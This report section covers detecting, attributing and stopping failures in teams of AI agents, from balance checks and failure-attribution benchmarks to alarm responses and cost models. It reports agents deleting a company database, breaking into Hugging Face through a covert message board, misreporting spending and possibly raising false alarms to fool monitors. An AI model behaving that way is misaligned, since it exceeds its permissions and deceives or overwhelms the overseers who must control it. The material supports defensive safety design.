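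### What balances at an agent's boundary

Suppose an operator gives a team of three agents 1,000 credits to spend on computing. An hour later, the provider's records show that the team has spent 700 credits and still holds 240. That accounts for 940, so 60 are missing. If each agent has its own account, the operator can do the same sum for each one:

| Agent | Received | Passed on | Spent | Still held | Imbalance |
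|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 700 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 400 | 0 | 250 | 90 | 60 |
| C | 300 | 0 | 250 | 50 | 0 |

The credits went missing at agent B. The operator can freeze B's account immediately, without reading anything B has written or knowing why the credits are missing.

The weaknesses of differential protection also carry over. The figures have to come from the provider, because an agent that misreports its own spending can hide the gap. A payment that has left B's account but not yet reached the provider's produces the same imbalance of 60, so the operator has to compare both records as of the same moment. If the operator allows discrepancies of up to 2% of turnover, the check finds the missing 60 credits in a team that handles 1,000, but not in one that handles 10,000.

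A balance check also passes anything the ledger records correctly. If B pays 60 credits on a forged invoice, the money enters and leaves its account, so the imbalance is zero. A differential relay would not have tripped on the overload on the Sammis-Star line for the same reason.

With access rights, the operator can compare the keys in use with a list of those it has issued. If it has issued ten keys and twelve are in use, it did not issue two of them. But copying a key, unlike spending a credit, leaves the original in place. If B gives C a copy of its key, the count stays at ten, and the operator has to check who is using each key to find the copy.

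Information has the same problem, because an agent can send a document to five others and still have it. An operator can instead have the software label everything that comes from an outside source, such as a web page, and pass the label on to whatever an agent writes after reading it. The labels show which agents a suspicious page could have influenced, and a safeguard could hold any payment that carries one. But they do not show whether the page is false, and they miss a figure that an agent invents, since it has no outside source. After a few exchanges, most messages may also carry a label.

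*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called CHIEF to the records of failed runs. CHIEF includes the closest thing to a balance check for correctness. If a step received valid inputs and produced a wrong output, the error began at that step. If the inputs were already wrong, the search moves upstream. This has the same form as a differential relay's test, but it relies on a language model to infer which step used which earlier result, write the criteria for a valid output and judge whether the output meets them. The test's accuracy therefore depends on the model's judgement, and Wang, Wu and colleagues warn that a mistaken link between steps can carry through to the diagnosis.

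### The earliest error that would have changed the outcome

Most work on failure attribution uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It starts with a failed run τ and a mistake that agent i made at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake is a decisive error. A run can contain several, and the definition selects the earliest:

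(i\*, t\*) = the agent and step with the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and τ^(i,t) is the run with agent i's action at step t corrected.

In the earlier example of three agents and a wrong report, suppose the invented figure appears at step 2, the calculation at step 5 and the report at step 8. Correcting either the figure at step 2 or the result at step 5 would have made the report correct. The definition attributes the failure to the first agent because step 2 comes first.

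Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right step. Agent accuracy is usually higher because an agent may act many times in a run. A safeguard can pause the faulty agent without identifying the step, but it needs the step to undo the damage, because anything the agent sent from that step on may be wrong.

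Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs on web research and reasoning tasks. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team of agents. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system with five agents. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.7 steps per run for the algorithm-assembled teams and 51.6 for Magentic-One.

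Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them. That pace is too slow to guide a safeguard that has seconds or minutes to act. The best automated methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested identified the faulty agent 53.5% of the time and the faulty step 14.2% of the time.

### What newer models achieve

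Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on Who&When. They do not give the number of test transcripts, but the percentages point to it. Every score on the long, hand-crafted transcripts is a whole number of 28ths, and every score on the short ones is a whole number of 63rds. That would be about half of each group, with the rest presumably used for training. On that basis, the results for Claude Opus 5 are:

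| Transcripts | Target | Correct | Accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Agent | 23 of 28 | 82.14% | 64–92% |
| Long | Step | 10 of 28 | 35.71% | 21–54% |
| Short | Agent | 42 of 63 | 66.67% | 54–77% |
| Short | Step | 32 of 63 | 50.79% | 39–63% |

The ranges (Wilson intervals) account only for the uncertainty that comes from the small number of transcripts. They are too wide to show whether the agent is easier to identify in long runs, or to rank the leading models. Claude Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of the long transcripts and GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 33 of the short ones, in each case one more than Opus 5.

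Zheng and colleagues count the agent as correct if it is the one acting at the predicted step, so a prediction can have the right agent but the wrong step. Opus 5 made 13 such predictions on the long transcripts. A safeguard that followed its answers would have paused the right agent in 23 runs and the wrong one in five. In ten of those 23 runs, it would also have had the correct step from which to start undoing the damage.

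The long transcripts in this test may also be easier than those in the full benchmark because they are shorter, averaging 29 steps instead of 51.6. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier results in which step accuracy fell from about 15% on runs of ten steps to almost zero on runs of nearly 100.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether small models contain more information about the error than their answers show. They gave transcripts to seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the models' internal activity at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score each step from this activity, and took the highest-scoring step as the predicted location of the error.

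The probes had higher step accuracy than the best of three prompting methods in all 14 combinations of model and transcript type. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 14.29% to 47.62% on the short transcripts and from 7.14% to 28.57% on the long ones. The probe's accuracy on the short transcripts is close to what Opus 5 achieved through prompting.

This is promising for a safeguard, because a small model with a probe could run quickly beside the agents. But a probe needs labelled failures for training and access to the model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues could also have placed the probe at either of two points in any layer, and they do not explain how they chose the one whose score they report. If they picked the best place using the test transcripts, the scores are too high.

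### Specialised methods and their running times

Other methods from 2026 add structure to the search, and several have results on all 58 long and 126 short runs. EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, traces information back from the visible failure, looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves, and then tries to identify the correction that would have saved the run. DCFA builds a graph of dependencies between steps and tests possible corrections around its first candidate for the error. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the language model's reasoning with a small trained network that scores every step.

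| Method | Has the correct answer to the task | Long runs: agent / step | Short runs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA, with GPT-4o | No | 74.14% / 32.76% | 66.67% / 50.00% |
| CHIEF, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 72.41% / 29.31% | 68.80% / 45.60% |
| DCFA, average of six models | Yes | – / 20.69% | – / 44.79% |
| StepFinder | No | – / 22.99% | – / 29.63% |

EMFA runs on a much older model but scores about as well as Opus 5 with plain prompting. The test sets differ, so this does not show which is better. It suggests, though, that neither a newer model nor a more elaborate search has yet raised step accuracy much above a third on long runs or a half on short ones.

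On the short runs, access to the correct answer raises CHIEF's agent accuracy from 68.80% to 76.80%. Developers have that answer when they debug an agent on a test task, but it is rarely available to a safeguard, because operators who already knew the answer would have little need for the agents.

The methods' running times vary by a factor of several hundred. StepFinder takes 0.61 seconds on a short run and 3.56 seconds on a long one. In the same comparison, GPT-4o takes 3 to 4 seconds if it reads the whole transcript at once and 26 to 35 seconds if it judges one step at a time. DCFA takes about 300 seconds. After the first 32 seconds, it has a hypothesis that is right 30.05% of the time, and the remaining time raises that to 32.74%. For a safeguard, that gain would seldom justify more than four minutes of extra delay. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so only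 StepFinder and GPT-4o reading the whole transcript at once could have produced an answer before it finished.

Repeating the run can improve accuracy, but it takes longer still. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' comparison, FAMAS replayed the task many times and looked for statistical patterns. It found the right step in 41.38% of the long runs, with access to the correct answer. It used 431,620 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF. A safeguard could use replay only in a copy of the environment, because repeating a real payment or deletion would do more harm.

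Better records improve attribution even without replay. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports tests on 220 other failed runs, for which the researchers kept each agent's full inputs as well as its outputs. A differential relay similarly measures current on both sides of the zone it protects. With complete records, the researchers' main method found the right agent in about 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, the figures were 54% and 17%. They also estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

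Trained methods also may not transfer to other systems. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on runs from six multi-agent systems. On 790 test runs of the same kind, it identified the right agent 81.01% of the time and the right step 63.29%. On Who&When, without further training, the figures were 45.65% and 20.10%. The accuracy of StepFinder, trained on the same data, fell by a similar amount. The network's output was still useful as a hint, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step accuracy on Who&When from 22.28% to 43.48%. An operator that changes its agents' roles or tools should therefore expect to retest a trained locator, much as a utility has to check relay settings after changing its network.

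### A live safeguard has less to go on

All of these tests applied the methods to finished runs that were known to have failed, so there was always an error to find. Most methods could also use later steps to judge earlier ones. A live safeguard has to work on an incomplete run that will probably succeed.

Later steps appear to help StepFinder considerably. One part of its network reads each transcript both forwards and backwards. When Zhu and colleagues replaced that part with one that reads only forwards, step accuracy fell from 22.99% to 9.20% on the long runs and from 29.63% to 25.93% on the short ones. Another part of the network could still use later steps, so a live version, which would have no later steps to use, might do worse than this.

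The small models' scores in the same comparison match their step-by-step results, so Zheng and colleagues appear to have shown Opus 5 the transcripts one step at a time, which is closer to live use. But because every transcript contained a decisive error, the test could not measure how often the model would raise an alarm in a healthy run.

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present an auditor that sees only the steps so far. After each step, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies a step and an agent. They argue that methods built for finished runs cannot simply be used for this task, because those methods assume that the run has failed.

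Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2,300 successful and failed runs in coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. A simple training method produced a model that classified every run as safe, so they first trained it on pairs of transcripts that differed by a single step, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. The resulting model scored up to 19.9% higher than the strongest commercial model they tested, on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms. Its errors in locating the step were a third as large.

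This is the most relevant evidence for live use, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues removed successful runs in which a tool call was invalid or a step strayed from its goal, so that the auditor would not learn to ignore warning signs. In real use, agents often make such mistakes and recover, so the tests do not establish how often the auditor would stop a run that would have succeeded.

Even a low rate of false alarms per step can stop many healthy runs. Suppose that runs last 29 steps, 5% of them fail, and an auditor raises a false alarm at 1% of healthy steps, independently each time. It would stop 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%, of the healthy runs. In 1,000 runs, that is about 240 false alarms. If the auditor also caught 45 of the 50 failures, about one alarm in six would be genuine. If it named the right agent in 82% of those failures, about one alarm in eight would stop the agent responsible.

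An operator could require two alarms in a row or a higher level of suspicion, but would then detect some failures later or miss them. This is the familiar conflict between dependability and security, and it is worse here because the auditor makes a new decision at every step.

### Failures without a single responsible agent

The benchmarks assume that each failure has one decisive error, but experts often disagree about where it is. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from one who thought it reasonable to start by writing code.

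In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by marking defensible answers as wrong. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered many of the causes that the experts had named. This helps with debugging, because a developer can examine several explanations, but a safeguard that must pause one agent still has to choose between them.

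Which agent is blamed can also depend on the rule. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, the fact-checker, misses it. The first agent is responsible under the earliest-error rule in Who&When. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* assigns the failure to the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Either answer is reasonable for a developer, but a safeguard that paused only the checker would leave the first agent running unchecked.

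Wang, Wu and colleagues give an example that even the rule does not settle. A task required a place within a five-minute walk, and the failure became visible at step 19. The cause could have been the coordinating agent's instructions at step 14 or the web-browsing agent's failure to apply the limit at step 16.

In other runs, several errors combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe one in which agents worked on a puzzle about a missing character in a computer program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. They judge that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have reduced the damage without fully resolving the failure. For cases where no single correction restores the right outcome, they therefore extend the definition of the decisive error to the one whose correction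 comes closest to restoring it, which here is step 12. That gives a debugger a place to start, but it doesn't mean the other two agents were sound. Wang, Wu and colleagues add that they have not tested CHIEF on failures that build up from a series of small deviations.

Methods can look for several faulty agents at once. Jiang and colleagues tested ASCon on 600 runs, each of which could contain more than one faulty agent. It scored 86.48% on a measure that penalises both faulty agents missed and agents wrongly flagged, but only 31.80% when it also had to identify each agent's type of error. On Who&When, the score for finding the agents fell to 44.76%.

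Sometimes no agent is at fault on its own. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs which found that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. For example, two agents might each be allowed to pay invoices of up to $500, with each one's instructions leaving duplicate checks to the other. If a $400 invoice reaches both, both pay it without breaking a rule. Skipping either payment would have prevented the loss, so the counterfactual test could point to either agent. Choosing the earlier payment would blame an agent that paid a valid invoice on time.

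A check around the pair of agents detects this failure, because one $400 invoice came in and $800 went out, but checking each agent separately misses it, because each received one invoice and paid it once.

### How small a zone can be

A zone can be as small as one agent for money, computing credits and access keys, if an independent record covers everything that crosses the zone's boundary. The operator still needs a second check around the group to catch failures like the double payment.

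A zone of one agent is too small for errors in what agents write or decide. The best methods above still name the wrong agent in roughly 18% to 33% of runs, even though they were applied to finished runs already known to have failed. In North American power networks, misoperations are about 4% to 7% of operations. The two rates measure different things, but a utility would be unlikely to accept a relay that opened the wrong breaker in one fault out of five.

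A short list of likely steps does not solve the problem either. When Zhu and colleagues tuned StepFinder to give its three most likely steps, the list included the right one in 64.81% of the short runs, where three steps are about a third of the transcript, but in only 35.06% of the long runs.

The evidence therefore supports a zone that includes all the agents working on a shared task, along with their tools and the messages between them. If a safeguard detects a failure in such a group and has checked what came in from outside, the operator can be fairly confident that the cause lies inside. To get smaller zones, the operator would have to divide the work among smaller groups and check the results that pass between them. Those checks only have to identify which group produced a bad result from good inputs, not which agent.

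## Which route suits an AI safeguard that can neither wait nor locate?

When a safeguard raises an alarm about a group of agents and can neither wait nor identify which one is responsible, the operator can respond in at least five ways, most of which have a counterpart in power networks.

### Five responses to one alarm

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in graded order, so that an agent's own safeguard can act before the group's | An inner safeguard that finishes within a known time | Harm grows during the wait |
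| Stop the most suspected agent | Fast and accurate attribution | The wrong agent stops, or other agents carry on with faulty data they have already received |
| Stop the group unless a neighbouring safeguard objects | A neighbour that can quickly establish that the failure is elsewhere | The neighbour notices nothing or answers late, and a healthy group stops |
| Slow everyone | Harm that comes from many small actions | A single large action does its damage at any speed |
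| Stop the whole group, locate the cause and restart the rest | A brief, reversible stop and records that survive it | Healthy work is lost, and the failure may return after the restart |

Graded waiting requires the operator to know how long the inner safeguard can take. Under *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, operators would specify a maximum time to halt, the probability that an intervention succeeds and the conditions for recovery. An operator could use the maximum time to set a grading margin and the probability to estimate how often the outer safeguard would have to act.

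Stopping the most suspected agent depends on attributing the failure correctly, which the best methods do in about 67% to 82% of failed runs. Direct screening by a language model was right in only 42% to 53% in the tests reported in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The operator also has to decide how much suspicion justifies stopping an agent. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a defence that temporarily excludes agents whose rate of false statements exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.10 suppressed the most errors but disabled more agents, while 0.40 let errors spread. Accuracy was highest at 0.20.

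An alarm may come too late even when it correctly identifies the faulty output. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, compared several responses to a correct alarm on teams of seven agents at three sites. They counted a run as clean if no protected action, such as a device command, relied on the faulty data after the alarm.

| Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
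| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Stop every task downstream of the faulty agent | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Stop only what had used the faulty data | 54 of 54 | 83% |

The first two rows use the controls in A2A, Google's software for connecting agents, and the other two use the researchers' own system. When cancelling the faulty agent was not enough, the cause was always another agent that had read the faulty data before the alarm.

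Airlock, the method in the last row, keeps a record of what each agent reads. After an alarm, it uses the record to trace the faulty output forward, pauses every agent that has used it directly or indirectly, and blocks their pending actions. A finer version withdraws only the permissions through which the faulty data could do harm. Zhan and colleagues tested both versions in a building with real lamps and language-model agents. Both blocked every wrong command after the alarm. When the error was in the overall plan, the first version also stopped an assistant from answering questions about the day's schedule, while the finer one let it answer five of six questions correctly.

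These are the best measured results for any of the responses, but they depend on an alarm that identifies the source or can at least be traced back to it. Most of the comparison used scripted workers instead of language models. In a stress test with 63 agents, the central record fell as much as 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs was clean.

Stopping unless a neighbour objects resembles a blocking scheme between relays, where a relay trips if it receives no blocking signal. The objection can also come from people. Under a rule that OpenAI adopted after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the most severe alarms page its staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. OpenAI estimates that its current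 monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, so a 30-minute wait would have been short enough, though it would have been far too long for the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

Slowing everyone down is easy to automate, but a rate limit cannot prevent a single high-impact action, as the survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

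The Hugging Face incident also shows how stopping and restarting can fail. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal store of software packages that they had been using as a message board. OpenAI took the store offline the next day, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness it had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store and set up a new message board. The break-in at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

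OpenAI had removed one route the agents used, but the incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The restart was much like reclosing a breaker onto a permanent fault.

### What each response costs

A simple model shows when stopping every agent is worthwhile. Suppose 20 agents each do work worth $10 a minute, and one of them fails in a way that causes $1,000 of harm a minute until it stops. Locating the faulty agent takes 5 minutes, and restarting the group costs $500.

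- If the agents keep running until the operator has located the failure, the loss is 1,000 × 5 = $5,000.
- If the operator stops them all at once, the loss is 20 × 10 × 5 + 500 = $1,500.

When an alarm is real, stopping costs $1,500 and waiting costs $5,000, so stopping saves $3,500. When it is false, waiting costs nothing, but stopping still costs $1,500 if the alarm takes as long to clear. If a share p of alarms is real, waiting costs an average of $5,000 × p per alarm. Stopping is cheaper only when this exceeds $1,500, so more than 30% of alarms must be real.

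In general, stopping the group is cheaper when

p > (N × v + R / L) / h

where N is the number of agents, v the value of each one's work per minute, R the cost of a restart, L the time in minutes it takes to locate the failure, and h the harm per minute. The result depends heavily on h. At $200 a minute, waiting loses 200 × 5 = $1,000, so it is cheaper than stopping even if every alarm is real. If the harm instead starts at $1,000 in the first minute and doubles every minute, waiting loses $31,000 and stopping pays when more than about 5% of alarms are real.

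Waiting makes more sense when the faulty part can be located quickly. If locating it takes one minute instead of five, 70% of alarms must be real to justify a full stop, and if it takes less than 37.5 seconds, a full stop is never worthwhile. Slower location lowers this threshold, but never below 20%, the ratio of the group's output to the harm.

The other responses need further assumptions, which are only illustrative:

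- Slowing everyone to a tenth of normal speed cuts both harm and output to a tenth, and no restart is necessary.
- Neighbouring safeguards have 30 seconds to object before the group stops. They object to 80% of false alarms and never to real ones.
- The most suspected agent is the right one in 70% of real failures. Restarting it costs $25, a twentieth of the cost for the whole group.

| Response | Real alarm | False alarm | Average if 1 alarm in 6 is real | Average if 1 in 2 is real |
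|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running until located | $5,000 | $0 | $833 | $2,500 |
| Stop everyone | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Slow everyone to a tenth | $1,400 | $900 | $983 | $1,150 |
| Stop unless a neighbour objects | $2,000 | $300 | $583 | $1,150 |
| Stop the most suspected agent | $1,575 | $75 | $325 | $825 |

In the earlier example of an auditor that checks every step of a run, one alarm in six is real. At that rate, stopping everyone is the most wasteful response in the table, because five out of six stops achieve nothing.

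Stopping the most suspected agent looks best in both averages, mainly because a false alarm costs so little. But this assumes that the harm ends when the right agent stops. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, cancelling an agent known to be faulty gave a clean run only 29% of the time. If stopping the right agent ended the harm only that often, a real alarm would cost about $3,650, and the average when half of alarms are real would be about $1,860, more than the cost of stopping everyone. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since a single faulty action was enough to spoil a run in the tests.

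The model also covers graded waiting. Waiting one minute for an inner safeguard costs $1,000 if the alarm is real. If the inner safeguard fails, the outer one still has to stop the group, which costs another $1,500. For a real alarm, waiting is therefore better than stopping immediately only if the inner safeguard handles more than two-thirds of failures.

### Stopping a smaller group

The operator may be able to name a few agents, say five, with a 90% chance that the culprit is among them. Stopping them for 5 minutes costs $250 in lost work and, if restart costs are proportional, $125 to restart. The 10% chance of missing the culprit adds an expected cost of 0.1 × $5,000 = $500.

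A real alarm then costs $875 on average instead of $1,500, and a false one costs $375. Stopping these five agents is cheaper than waiting when more than about 8% of alarms are real, compared with 30% for stopping all twenty. If restarting five agents costs as much as restarting twenty, the threshold rises to about 17%. When an alarm is real, stopping all twenty is cheaper if the chance that the five include the faulty agent is below 77.5%.

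Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, provide a way to form such a group. Their method selects a continuous stretch of steps that contains the decisive error with a probability the user chooses:

1. Take past failed runs in which the decisive error is known.
2. Use any attribution method to score how likely different stretches of each run are to contain an error.
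3. For each run, find the lowest threshold at which the selected stretch still includes the true error.
4. Put these thresholds in ascending order. With 99 past runs and a target of 90%, use the 90th.
5. In a new failed run, select the stretch that this threshold gives.

If the new run is drawn from the same kind of runs as the past ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any position among theirs. The chance that the stretch contains the error is therefore at least 90%, and with 99 past runs it is less than 91%. This guarantee holds even if the attribution method is poor, but the stretch will be longer. In the worst case it covers the whole run, and the operator must again stop everyone.

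A safeguard could pause every agent that acted during the selected stretch, along with any agent that has used their output since. How many agents can keep running depends on the team, since six steps might involve two agents or six. The guarantee also covers only finished, failed runs with one decisive error. It may no longer hold if the operator changes the agents or their tasks. Because it is an average over many runs, it could be much weaker for an unusual kind of failure. Feng and colleagues confirmed the guarantee on several systems and used the method to return agents to a point before the error.

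### Three existing proposals

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for large markets in which agents trade services. They trip on signs such as a rapid rise in transactions, one group's unusual hold on resources or a burst of new tools. The mildest response slows particular agents or parts of the market by raising their costs or limiting their requests, and the strongest pauses all non-essential activity. The market resumes full operation once somebody has analysed and classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

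The proposal therefore begins by slowing some agents and ends with non-selective tripping. It gives no thresholds or times, so an operator could not yet tell whether a full pause would do more harm than it prevented. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest dividing the market into nested parts with monitored gateways between them, much as DC breakers divide a grid into zones. These divisions could matter as much as the breakers because they limit how many agents have to stop. The paper calls for prototypes, starting with narrow and controllable uses.

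*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulates 17 agents at a financial institution. When an agent fails its test, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. The simulation forces the agent that manages trade execution to fail. The system then blocks the two agents that use its output directly and the four that use it indirectly, and leaves the other ten running.

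This is selective because the system has identified the failed agent and the agents that depend on it. Suppose it had not identified the failed agent, and the only visible symptom in the same network were a wrong report from agent 15, which formats reports. The cause could be agent 15 or any of the six agents it depends on. To stop all seven and everything that depends on them, the system would have to halt 13 agents and leave four running. That is more than the seven it stops when the cause is known, but a dependency map alone still avoids a complete halt.

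The rule may still stop more than it needs to, because an agent that could use another's output may not have done so. This is why tracing actual use preserved more healthy work in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

Narayanan and Nagaraj add a monitor that compares each agent's written reasoning with an approved baseline. If the deviation is moderate, a human reviews it while the agent keeps working. If the deviation is large or the review takes too long, the agent is quarantined. The review limit for the riskiest agents is two days, so a moderate deviation stops them unless somebody objects, but it can take two days to do so. The monitor separated healthy agents from altered ones perfectly in a simulation, but the simulation used artificial data and no language model. With a poorly matched calibration, the monitor would have flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the riskiest tier.

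*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly. For an AI system that actively resists control, people would authorise increasingly severe measures, from isolating systems within one data centre to shutting down networks and even electrical power. Each measure would stay in place until people had verified that lifting it was safe. Gruetzemacher does not assume that anyone can identify the AI systems responsible, and accepts that indiscriminate disruption may be necessary.

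Its rule for choosing a measure resembles the cost model. A measure becomes appropriate when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the measure itself. That threshold is right if the alarm is certain, but if only one alarm in three is real, a real incident should threaten about three times as much damage as containment would do before containment is worthwhile. Gruetzemacher addresses this by requiring very high confidence for the most drastic measures, and considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for them.

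Nobody appears to have tested any of the three proposals on working AI agents. The tests by Zhan and colleagues come closest, and they support tracing and isolating affected agents more than stopping a whole group.

### Objections to stopping first

If a stop interrupts an agent after it has sent $500 to a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, the agent may pay again when it resumes. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool action will run exactly once. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports that recovery failures were common when agents returned to saved checkpoints, because restoring an agent does not restore the outside world. Agents may also misjudge the new situation. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), even capable web agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions after a user interrupted them with new instructions.

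The main remedy is to make repetition harmless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives three conditions that each make a retry safe: evidence that the action did not happen, an action that has no further effect when repeated, or a filter that removes duplicates. For example, if each payment has its own number, the bank can reject a second request with the same number. *MI9* (2025) proposes a milder stop that lets an agent finish its current task but blocks new plans until somebody has reviewed it. This avoids half-finished work but is unsuitable if the current task is the harmful one.

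The stop also has to work. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that cancellations and timeouts in the frameworks it tested can leave work running. Enforcing the stop outside the framework, where agents call their tools, closed every gap the tests had found. Stopping a run need not discard its completed work. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first withdraws an interrupted run's permission to publish anything, then passes its valid completed work to the run that replaces it.

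Restarting all the agents at once can cause a surge in activity. Suppose each agent normally receives one task a minute and can handle at most 1.25. After a 5-minute stop, it has five tasks waiting and needs 20 minutes at full speed to catch up. During that time the group is 25% busier than usual, which could trip a breaker that responds to rising activity, like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose. There seem to be no measurements of such surges among agents. The nearest evidence is a test in which Zhan and colleagues returned a group to an earlier checkpoint, and the agents reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions.

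The operator can restart a few agents at a time, which spreads the load and may help locate the failure. If the failure returns when the third batch restarts, that batch is the first place to look, although the cause could also be an interaction with agents already running. Raising the alarm threshold during the restart would avoid false trips but make a real failure easier to miss. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting in a restricted safe mode and staying in it until people verify that the threat is gone, so that a returning failure can do less damage.

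An attacker, or one of the agents, might trigger alarms on purpose. In the cost model, four false alarms an hour that each stop the whole group would cost $6,000, half of what the group produces in an hour. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring from the agents to make it harder to manipulate. An operator can also stop smaller groups, so that each false alarm interrupts less work, or require two independent signals before a full stop, though this would miss some real failures. Ignoring alarms after several false ones would be risky, because an attacker could raise false alarms first and do the real damage afterwards.

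Stopping agents can destroy evidence. A complete shutdown may erase an agent's working memory, and an intermittent failure may leave no trace once the agents are idle. Open Grid measures voltage after the breakers open, and the equivalent for agents would be a record kept outside them. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log that systems can add to but never alter. Pausing agents preserves more than terminating them, and when OpenAI took its compromised software store offline, it kept the store's storage. Waiting for more evidence is not always an option. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an assistant that drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a stop.

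Stopping an agent can itself be dangerous, for example if it is controlling a chemical process or is halfway through a set of trades that are safe only if all of them are completed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Kolt, who notes that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting may be impractical because of the economic loss, and that its sub-agents may need stopping too. Suppose one of the 20 agents in the cost model causes $1,000 of damage for every minute it is stopped. Stopping all the agents then costs (190 + 1,000) × 5 + 500 = $6,450, more than the $5,000 lost by waiting.

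If the operator stops the other 19 agents and leaves that one running, the cost is 190 × 5 + 500 = $1,450. If all 20 are equally suspect, there is also a 5% chance that the exempt agent is the faulty one, which adds $250. The total of $1,700 is far below the cost of waiting, which explains why Tomašev and colleagues would pause only non-essential activity. But the exempt agent needs its own protection, such as a tested fallback that can take over its work or a safeguard that withdraws only the agent's most dangerous permissions.
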